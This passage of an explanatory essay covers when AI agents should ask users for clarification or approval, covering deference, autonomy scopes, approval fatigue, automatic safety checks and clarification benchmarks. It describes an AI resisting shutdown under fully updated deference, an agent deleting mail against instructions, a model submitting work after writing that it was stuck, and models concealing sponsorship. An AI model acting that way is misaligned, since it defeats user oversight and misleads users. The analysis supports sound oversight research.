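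But the AI could avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which set is correct, and then act on that set itself. If it is much more capable than people are, it may expect this to work out better than leaving the matter to them. Since it can foresee that it will learn which set is correct, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the correct preferences by watching people. Arbital points out that this undermines the reason for deferring. The AI defers because it expects people's behaviour to fit the correct preferences, and if the behaviour does fit, the AI can learn about those preferences by watching people.

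One reply is that an agent would be right not to stop if it really has learned what people want and can achieve it better than they can. The danger is an agent that has learned the wrong thing, because its initial assumptions ruled out the truth or it drew the wrong conclusions from the evidence. On this view, the fault lies in how the agent learns, not in using uncertainty to make it defer.

This locates the problem more precisely but doesn't solve it, because people want an off switch mainly to protect against errors in what the agent has learned. An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but is unsure what that colour is. It has a reason to ask people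 which colour they prefer, but not whether they want paperclips.

Another reply is that an agent may never come close to learning everything. People change their minds, and new tasks raise questions that old evidence doesn't settle. Uncertainty could therefore keep an agent deferential for a long time, even if it wouldn't keep an agent of unlimited ability deferential. This reply is fairly good for an agent that handles someone's files, but much weaker for a system that understands people better than they understand themselves.

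A milder version of the problem can still arise in everyday work. If an agent remembers that a user approved its last 20 deletions, it may become confident enough to delete the next folder without asking, even though the user may want to keep that one. A requirement to ask before serious steps is therefore safer if it applies regardless of the agent's confidence.

### Agreeing on a scope of autonomy

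Under OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, the user and the assistant agree on a "scope of autonomy" before the assistant works independently. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects it may cause (including spending), and when it must pause for clarification or approval. It also has an expiry time, after which the assistant must stop until someone authorises a new scope.

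In OpenAI's example of the trip to London, the $4,000 budget limits a side effect and the 24-hour limit sets when the permission expires. For the old backups, the user and agent might agree that the agent will free 50 gigabytes without spending anything and may move files to the external drive. They might also agree that it will pause before deleting any file without a second copy, and that its permission will end at eight that evening.

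Agreeing on a scope lets the user settle several matters at once, while they are already thinking about the task. The expiry time is also a practical answer to the worry about fully updated deference, because the agent's permission ends at eight even if it is sure by then that it knows what the user wants.

The agent also needs to know whose approval counts. Under OpenAI's rules, web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority unless an instruction from someone with authority grants it. If an agent reads in an email that the finance department has approved a payment, the email is evidence of what the department wants, but it doesn't authorise the agent to pay.

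Limiting an agent's scope helps only if the agent stays within it. In early 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants, deleted mail from a user's inbox even though the user had told it to confirm first.

An approval prompt built into the harness is a firmer limit, because the harness can block an action until someone approves it. This limit still depends on that person reading the prompt.

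### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic warns that so many prompts lead to "approval fatigue".

The 93% approval rate doesn't show how often users made mistakes, because approving a harmless command is correct. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and approve 930. If 70 of the actions were bad and users refused exactly those, they made no mistakes. If 70 were bad but users refused 70 prompts at random, they approved about 65 bad ones. If all 1,000 were harmless, the only mistakes were the 70 refusals.

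Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97% and acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. By comparison, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, but plans may also contain more that a reasonable person would want to change.

Measuring errors directly requires knowing which actions are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

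The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. The study's prompts also concerned commands, and people might respond differently when asked which of their files to delete. But the decline during sessions fits the explanation that people stop reading prompts after seeing many of them. This evidence is weaker if the testers with the longest sessions differed from the rest, for example by clicking through everything quickly.

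If the principal in the earlier example let through bad actions as often as these testers did, and approved every good one, deferring would be worth 7 − 6 × 0.864 = 1.8. At the rate after 50 prompts, it would be worth 1.3, compared with 1 for acting without asking. The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, because someone who clicks yes out of habit hasn't noticed what is at stake.

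By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

### Replacing most prompts with an automatic check

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has another model check actions that could do damage. Safe ones go ahead without a prompt. If the check blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October the company said it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

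Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to testers. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they stopped. In the worked example, using auto mode would be worth 6.3 if it let through 11% of bad actions and never blocked a good one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

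A dangerous command in an experiment may be easier to recognise than a well-meaning agent going too far. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though the sample is small. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

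An automatic check can detect that deleting a set of backups is serious and that the instructions don't specify which set, but it can't determine which one the user wants. The check can stop the deletion, but the agent still has to ask the user. Under Anthropic's own rules, a request to clean up old branches is not sufficient permission to delete a batch of them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose which mode to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their tasks were. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

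The code editor Cursor has a similar mode. Its developers report that about 7% of conversations in this mode are interrupted at least once, whereas some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures don't show how much interruptions fell, because the first counts conversations and the second counts actions.

### How often agents stop and how often people interrupt

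People can also stay involved without approval prompts, because agents can stop on their own and people can interrupt them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the two in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew as tasks became more complex. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

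The next table shows the most common reasons, from samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 turns that Claude completed. Claude itself sorted them into categories.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test output or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
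| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude stopped much more often to offer a choice or clarify a request than to get approval for an action it had already chosen. This is encouraging because choosing between approaches gives the user more influence than answering yes or no. Claude also asked more often than people interrupted it, but it may not always have asked at the right times. Almost a third of interruptions supplied context or corrected something, and in some of those cases Claude probably should have asked. Anthropic also cautions that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may have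 affected how often Claude stopped.

People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that people interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users approve less in advance and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but people who use an agent for hundreds of sessions may have supervised it differently from the start.

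Watching an agent and interrupting it works well when mistakes develop slowly or are easy to undo, as with most code edits. It does little to prevent damage from a single command that erases a disk. On Anthropic's public API, where customers build their own agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. A harness could therefore require approval for those actions and still ask people far less often than Claude Code originally did. It would be harder to recognise irreversible actions reliably, since Anthropic's figure comes from a model's judgement of individual actions out of context.

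### What an approval prompt should show

Users are more likely to read permission prompts that appear rarely, but they also need enough information to answer them. "Run cleanup.sh?" gives only the script's name, while the user needs to know what the script will do, such as delete 4,100 files copied from their old laptop. Anthropic's automatic check similarly judges an action by its real effect, however harmless the command looks.

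The approval prompt should also include any other plausible reading of the request. For the old backups, it can list both sets and let the user pick either, both or neither, so that it also serves as a clarifying question.

The agent should put consequences that the user might not expect near the top of the prompt. For the laptop copies, it might state that 31 photographs have no second copy and can't be restored after deletion. For a change to a shared system, it should name the other people or services affected. If the agent could take a milder step, such as moving the files, the user should be able to choose that too.

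Having the harness gather these facts is safer than relying on the agent's description. An agent that has misunderstood the task will describe the action according to that misunderstanding, and it may give a persuasive reason for going ahead. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automatic check because they could lead it to a bad decision. A person needs some explanation of why the agent wants to act, but the list of files and the warning about missing copies should come from the disk.

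Permission prompts won't help much if the user sees 50 of them in an afternoon. Developers can reserve the full prompt for steps that are serious or hard to undo, and cover routine work with an agreed scope or an automatic check.

### How long consent should last

An approval should cover only the action described in the prompt and the items listed there. If a user approves a folder's deletion on Monday but the agent doesn't delete it until Friday, the user may have added files in the meantime. The harness can save the list of files the user saw and ask again if the folder's contents have changed. The approval should also expire when the task ends or the agreed time runs out, whichever comes first.

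One approval is also poor evidence that the user would approve a similar action. Anthropic found that its automatic check sometimes mistook consent to one action for consent to a later one. A user tired of approving the same harmless step can give standing permission, but it should be narrow. Auto mode keeps rules that allow particular tools, such as code formatters, and suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

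Restrictions should last longer than permissions. If a user says "ask me before you delete anything", the agent should assume the instruction still applies next week, because an unnecessary question does much less harm than an unwanted deletion. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction from the same person can replace an earlier one, so the user can withdraw the restriction at any time.

The agent may also lose track of a restriction during a long task. OpenAI notes that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process, in which case the software leaves part of it out, and the user may not know which part. An instruction to ask before deleting should still apply if it is left out. The harness can store it separately and block deletions until the user has answered.

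## Training agents to ask and testing whether they do

A harness can block a deletion until the user answers, but it can't make the agent notice a second set of backups or ask a useful question about it. Those behaviors depend largely on how developers train the model, and the usual methods do little to encourage them.

### Why training favours guessing

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The agent attempts each task many times, and training makes the choices that led to success more likely. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and is 80% sure that "remove the old backups" means the laptop copies. If it guesses, its average reward is 0.8. If nobody in the training environment can answer questions, an attempt that ends with a question gets 0, so guessing would have a higher average reward even if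 the agent were only 10% sure.

An agent that asks a simulated user and gets an answer earns the full reward of 1, but so does an agent that guesses correctly, so training reinforces lucky guesses as strongly as informed choices. A wrong guess earns 0 whether the agent used the wrong date format or deleted the only copy of someone's photographs, so this reward doesn't train the agent to be more careful when more is at stake. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about tests of coding agents, which give an agent that guesses correctly the same score as one that asked to be certain.

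Training experiments support part of this account. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about company accounts, some of them ambiguous. The model could ask for clarification from GPT-4o, which played the user. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model asked about just 8.7% of the ambiguous questions, even though answers were better in versions that asked far more often. The model was already guessing before this training, when it never asked, and the reward barely taught it to ask, probably because a model that hardly ever asks has few chances to discover that asking helps.

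*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on IN3, a set of instructions, some vague and some complete. Rewarding a 4-billion-parameter model for its results barely changed its accuracy in judging whether to ask, which went from 65.7% to 66.1%. The same kind of training raised its score on simulated travel planning from 26.7% to 42.3%, but that score includes credit for finding out the user's preferences.

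Developers also train models on people's preferences between replies. Raters who compare single replies can't see how the conversation would have continued, so they may well prefer an answer that assumes the wrong year to a clarifying question, because the answer looks complete. The evidence for this is weaker. Li and colleagues cite a method by Zhang, Knox and Choi that relabels such comparisons after simulating later turns, which addresses the problem but doesn't measure how raters behave. Huang and colleagues adapted two other methods that learn from simulated conversations, and these reached 66.1% and 67.9% on IN3, little better than the untrained model. Taking later turns into account therefore doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

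### Rewarding useful questions

CIGAsk, the method that Li and colleagues propose, adds two rewards to the one for the final answer. The first depends on how much the user's reply helps. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply in view and again with the reply removed:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

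If the reply raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for this question is 0.33.

In one example, a table gives figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", meaning the one for 2019. A model that relied on prompting asked for more context. The user repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028, which was wrong. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure, 73,260.

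This reward has no effect on attempts in which the model never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward at the end of each attempt, based on labels that show which questions are ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

When a question is clear, the model earns no bonus for choosing not to ask for clarification. Only 16% of the questions in the main dataset are ambiguous, so with such a bonus the model could easily have collected rewards without learning to ask.

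The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed each reward. The answer score measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the final answer's wording matches the correct answer's.

| Rewards added to the one for the answer | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Reply's usefulness only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Signed reward only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
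| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The signed reward mainly determined how often the model asked, and the reward for useful replies improved the answers it gave afterwards. Removing the signed reward also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In most of these failures, the model either answered its own question or restated the user's request without asking anything.

Even with both rewards, the model asked for clarification too often. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, about 60% of its clarifying questions were about clear requests. The same method did better on this measure with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones.

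Using a fixed copy of the model to judge how useful its questions are also matters. When the model in training judged its own questions, it asked for clarification in only 23.3% of ambiguous cases, and its answer score fell to 0.607. Li and colleagues attribute this to the standard of judgement changing as the model changed.

An unreliable simulated user can spoil the training too. When a small model played the user, the trained model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight cases, the small model's reply was consistent with the intended meaning only once, while a larger model's was consistent every time. The researchers have not tested how well the method works with real users, who sometimes misunderstand questions or change their minds.

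### Comparing asking with carrying on

A question followed by a success may have contributed nothing, because the agent might have succeeded anyway. CLEAT, the method of Huang and colleagues, tries to measure the difference the question made. If h is the conversation so far and z is a missing detail, the value of asking about z is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Q is the expected result if the agent asks about z and then continues. V is the expected result if it continues, asking only the questions it would have asked anyway.

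To estimate this difference, the researchers run the agent several times from the same point in a task. They usually let it carry on in two runs and make it ask a promising question in two more. A fifth run starts with a different question, so that questions whose value is currently underestimated also get tried. Suppose the two runs without an added question score 0.4 and 0.6, and the two with the promising question score 0.7 and 0.9. The question is then worth the difference between the averages, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

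These comparisons train a small program, called the controller, to predict the value of each question. They also train the agent to choose questions and use the answers. When the system runs, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero.

This is a practical form of the value-of-information rule. The classical rule assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of an answer, whereas this version measures how much the answer helps the agent as it actually behaves. An agent that ignores the answer gains nothing from asking, and a question can also become less valuable as an agent improves. For example, one task was to write a program that averages figures from a file, but the instruction didn't specify which column to use. The untrained agent always used the first column, while the trained agent wrote a program that let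 the user choose, so asking about the column became less useful.

The next table shows the results on IN3. Qwen3-4B is the 4-billion-parameter model the researchers trained. The second column gives the share of missing details that the agent obtained, weighted by importance.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Judged correctly whether to ask | Missing details obtained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 54.3% |
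| Rewards for results | 66.1% | 53.7% |
| Demonstrations | 77.5% | 63.2% |
| CLEAT | 83.95% | 67.6% |

After training with CLEAT, the agent asked on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Its accuracy over all instructions was lower, so it must have done worse on the complete ones, asking needlessly on more than 16% of them. Part of the reason may be that CLEAT penalizes a question only if the test specifies a penalty. Otherwise, the controller asks whenever it predicts any gain. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions would have to add a penalty, such as those other researchers use for taking up the user's attention.

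Training on demonstrations worked fairly well here, but in the CIGAsk experiment, a model trained on about 1,300 example conversations containing clarifications still never asked a clarifying question in the test. Demonstrations are evidently not a dependable way to teach models to ask.

CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tried, but some of the gains were tiny. On telecom support tasks it scored 24.9%, compared with 24.2% for training on results, a gap smaller than the 2 or 3 points by which scores varied between runs. On AskMind, a set of problems with missing conditions, its lead over training on results in correct answers fell from 8.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter model to 2.1 points with the 8-billion-parameter model. It is unclear how much the method would help the much larger models behind commercial agents. The training also requires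 a simulated user, because it replays the same moment in an interaction five times, which would not be possible with a real person.

### A separate agent and a tool for asking

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the software around it. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster separated detecting gaps in the instructions from writing code. On an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults, their multi-agent system resolved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness.

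This division of work plausibly helps because agents with an obvious next step tend to take it even when the task description is missing, and an agent whose only job is to look for gaps has no such step to take. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that the *Ask or Assume?* method often misses necessary questions. *CONTRA* proposes searching broadly for possible questions and then checking which ones are necessary. With a limit of five questions, this approach scored higher than the *Ask or Assume?* method for coding agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands did.

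Many coding agents have a built-in way to ask questions. Claude Code has an AskUserQuestion tool, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. Such a tool makes asking an action the agent can choose, like editing a file or running a command. In the earlier comparison by Ji and colleagues, one model asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but those harnesses also differed in other ways.

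A tool for asking questions seems to help little unless the model has had some training in using it. Huang and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model a menu of up to six ready-made questions, and its accuracy in judging whether to ask rose only from 65.7% to 66.2%. When they also trained the model by rewarding it for results, the menu raised accuracy from 66.1% to 70.0%.

Elfeki and colleagues found that commercial models responded differently to being given a tool for asking questions. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave up less often but made more accuracy errors. The GPT models still made much the same mistakes, because they rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed, but in 45% of one class of its failures it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

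### What a sound test needs

A test of whether an agent asks when it should needs complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks. If every task were incomplete, an agent that always asked would look perfect. The complete version also shows whether the agent can do the task when it has full instructions. AM-BENCH and *Ambig-SWE* both use such pairs.

The test also needs to penalize needless questions, or an agent can do well by asking about everything. *LHAW* accounts for this by reporting the gain per question.

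Tests need to score task completion separately from whether the agent stayed within bounds. An agent that deletes the right backups and three other folders has completed the task, so a success rate alone may not reveal the damage. A failed run could mean either that the agent stopped safely or that it erased a database. UnderSpecBench catches such damage by checking the whole system.

The simulated user should answer only what the agent asks, as in the training by Deng and colleagues, so that vague questions don't score as well as precise ones. It also shouldn't be given information a real user wouldn't have, or the test would reward questions that real users can't answer.

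### HiL-Bench

Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI built HiL-Bench from 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks in existing tests. Human annotators added three to five "blockers" to each task, which are problems that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. For example, one question about motor racing asks for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". Other blockers are contradictions, such as a request for schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

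A language model plays the user. If the agent's question targets a blocker, the model supplies the missing detail. Otherwise it replies only "irrelevant question". Most blockers come to light only during the work, so asking everything at the start would not have worked. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 63% of the blockers in the database tasks when it had full access, but only 11% when it could read the tasks and not inspect the databases.

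The test's main measure combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The combined score is

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

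The table shows the results. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. In the full-information condition, the instructions included every detail that was otherwise missing.

| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 18.8% |
| Database, GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 38.0% | 23.0% | 28.7% |
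| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 61.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 69.2% | 25.5% | 35.7% |
| Software, GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 60.6% | 30.8% | 37.9% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 56.6% | 38.2% | 41.6% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 28.2% |

For the software tasks, the published Ask-F1 scores are a few points lower than the F1 formula gives when applied to the published precision and recall. The researchers may have calculated a score for each task and then averaged the scores.

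No model was good at asking clarifying questions about both databases and software. Claude's database questions were well aimed, but most of its software questions were irrelevant. The researchers suggest that models tend to guess on software tasks because they have learned so many common programming patterns, whereas they more easily notice when a term in an unfamiliar database is undefined.

The fall in the pass rate makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 62% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in about 15% of attempts, if the chances were independent. Recall therefore better shows how many gaps a model misses. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

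Every scored task in HiL-Bench contains gaps, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone whose instructions were complete. It also has no separate score for damage.

Elfeki and colleagues also used the test to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The model earned 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it discovered. Both its questions and its pass rate improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned a more general skill. But the rewards are lenient, because even without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A model could therefore learn to ask nearly three useless questions for every useful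 one.

### AppWorld-UL

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. Chen and colleagues started with tasks an agent could complete alone and changed them so that it had to involve the user. In one example, a user wants to return a shirt and buy a larger size. The agent may find several shirts and have to ask which one to return. If the larger size is out of stock, the agent has to say so and find out what the user wants instead. If the price has risen a lot, it should get approval before buying.

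Of the 516 tasks, 306 have one of these problems and 210 combine two or three. The simulated user has a list of questions and answers covering exactly what the researchers removed or changed. If the agent asks about anything else, the user deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". A program can therefore check whether the agent obtained every necessary answer, separately from whether it completed the task.

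The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. It completed 35.7% of the tasks that combined problems, which implies about 57% of those with a single problem. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks when it had to get missing information from the user and 78.1% when the researchers supplied that information. More than half of its failures therefore came from the need to involve the user, and 21.9% of the tasks were too hard for it even with the information supplied.

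AppWorld-UL tests whether agents ask for missing information and also whether they ask for approval, which most tests of clarifying questions leave out. An agent fails an approval task if it takes a consequential step without asking first, even if the user would have approved it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models follow the *Model Spec*, which includes the guidance on unclear intent and side effects. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply counts as compliant if its median grade is 6 or 7. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

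These figures are weak evidence of whether an agent would ask before deleting something. The published test covers only text conversations, and OpenAI uses other, internal tests for agentic behaviour. The test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and the overall figure weights trivial and serious clauses equally. Guo and Wolfe themselves advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, although people checked the written grading guidance it used.

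A test of the agentic guidance would need an environment with files to delete and money to spend, like those in UnderSpecBench and AppWorld-UL, because a model that asks a sensible question in a chat may still delete the files without asking when it has the tool to do so.

### A score that can prefer the more dangerous agent

A combined score such as Ask-F1 can rank agents in the wrong order when some mistakes are more serious than others. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 40 of them underspecified, and applies the formula to whole tasks instead of individual questions. An agent that asks on all 100 tasks has a precision of 40/100 and a recall of 40/40, so its F1 is 0.57. Another agent asks on only 20 tasks, all of them underspecified, so its precision is 20/20, its recall is 20/40 and its F1 is 0.67. The second agent scores higher, and its score would be the same however serious its mistakes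 were on the 20 underspecified tasks where it guessed instead of asking.

Suppose a correct result is worth 10, asking subtracts 2, and the user always answers correctly. The second agent gets 16 of its 20 silent guesses right. As before, a wrong date format is worth 3 and deleting the wrong backups is worth −200.

| | Asks on all 100 | Asks on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Total value if the tasks concern date formats | 800 | 932 |
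| Total value if the tasks concern deletions | 800 | 120 |

The agent with the higher F1 score is the better choice for date formats but the worse choice for deletions. With these figures, the agent that always asks is better whenever a wrong guess is worth less than −30.

Giving recall more weight doesn't solve the problem. F2, a common variant that does this, gives the first agent 0.77 and the second 0.56 for both deletions and date formats, even though the second agent is more useful for date formats. A pass rate would at least count the four wrong deletions as failures, but it would count four badly formatted dates the same way.

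A test can avoid this by reporting harmful actions separately and showing how often the agent asked before steps it couldn't undo. In the deletion tasks, that report would show that the first agent made no wrong deletions but asked 60 needless questions, while the second made four wrong deletions and asked no needless questions. A developer could then decide which agent to use for which work.

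## Who ends up making the choice

An agent that never deletes the wrong files can still make decisions that its user would have wanted to make. Suppose it deletes the laptop copies without asking, and the user would have chosen to delete those copies anyway. The agent would pass a test that inspects the disk. But the user didn't make the choice, and because they don't know there was a choice, they can't tell the agent what to do next time.

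### Three tests

An open choice stays with the principal if they knew there was a choice, saw the options they might plausibly have picked, and could still choose differently without much trouble. The trouble is small enough if it wouldn't put them off changing their mind, so two clicks would be acceptable but an evening spent recovering files would not.

A response can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who reads "Delete the laptop copies?" knows that they can refuse, but they may not know about the snapshots. If the agent sends a full account of both sets an hour after erasing one of them, the reader has the information but can no longer prevent the deletion.

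American law sets similar conditions for a principal's consent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises the law on people who act for others, and courts widely treat it as authoritative. Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an estate agent buying the client's house. The consent counts only if the agent disclosed every fact it should know would affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also be for a specific act, or for a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work.

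The rule on consent is for conflicts of interest, so it is stricter than most file-tidying tasks require. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment from the Restatement that is closer to the test of whether the principal can still choose otherwise. Under that comment, the principal's right of control presupposes that they can assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship at any point.

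### The six responses compared

The table applies the tests to the six responses to "remove the old backups".

| Response | Did the user know there was a choice? | Were the real options in view? | Could the user still choose otherwise at small cost? | Who made the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which set to delete | Yes | Yes, if they can also answer "both" or "neither" | Yes | The user |
| Ask permission to delete the laptop copies | Only whether to allow it | Only if the prompt mentions the snapshots | Yes, until they approve | The agent, subject to the user's veto |
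| State an assumption and delete the snapshots | Only if they read the message | Only if the message mentions the laptop copies | Only while the snapshots are recoverable | The agent, unless the user objects in time |
| Move the laptop copies to an archive | Only if the agent tells them | Only if the agent mentions both sets | Yes, while the archive lasts | The agent, for now |
| Stop | Only if the agent explains why | Only if the agent mentions both sets | Yes, until the disk fills up | Nobody yet |
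| Guess in silence | No | No | No | The agent |

Asking which set to delete is the only option that passes all three tests whatever else the agent writes, provided the question leaves room for other answers. Archiving the laptop copies leaves the user nearly as free if the agent says that it found two sets, archived that one and can restore it. Silently deleted files may also be recoverable for a month, but the user won't look for files they don't know are gone.

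Failing the tests doesn't make a response wrong. An agent that silently picks a date format fails them too, and most users would prefer that to being interrupted. The tests show only who made the choice. Whether it was worth interrupting the user to involve them depends on the stakes.

### Menus that leave something out

Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I delete the laptop copies or the snapshots?" The user might have preferred to delete only the files that appear in both sets, or to keep everything and buy a larger disk. In a hurry, they pick the snapshots. The user is recorded as having decided, but the agent had already ruled out the option they would have preferred.

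This usually happens because the agent listed only the options it had thought of. The list can also serve someone else's interests. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes a 2026 study by Wu and others in which most of 23 language models making commercial recommendations favored sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Cheong and colleagues point out that the models did not need to lie explicitly, because omission, biased framing and selective presentation were enough. For example, an agent might offer three flights and leave out the cheapest because another airline paid for its place. The user would then choose without having seen the real options.

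An agent should narrow the list of options it offers, because few users would read through 40 flights and narrowing the list is part of what they want from an agent. It can tell the user how it narrowed the list, for example by leaving out flights with two stops, and accept an answer that isn't on the list. It also shouldn't preselect an option unless it has a reason to think the user wants it, since people tend to leave a preselected option in place.

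### When nobody looks

A stated assumption or a reversible step leaves the choice with the user only if they look at it before it becomes permanent. Economists and psychologists have found that people change arrangements others have made for them much less often than one might expect.

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Employees could leave the plan or change their contribution at any time. Of those hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the company had set, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

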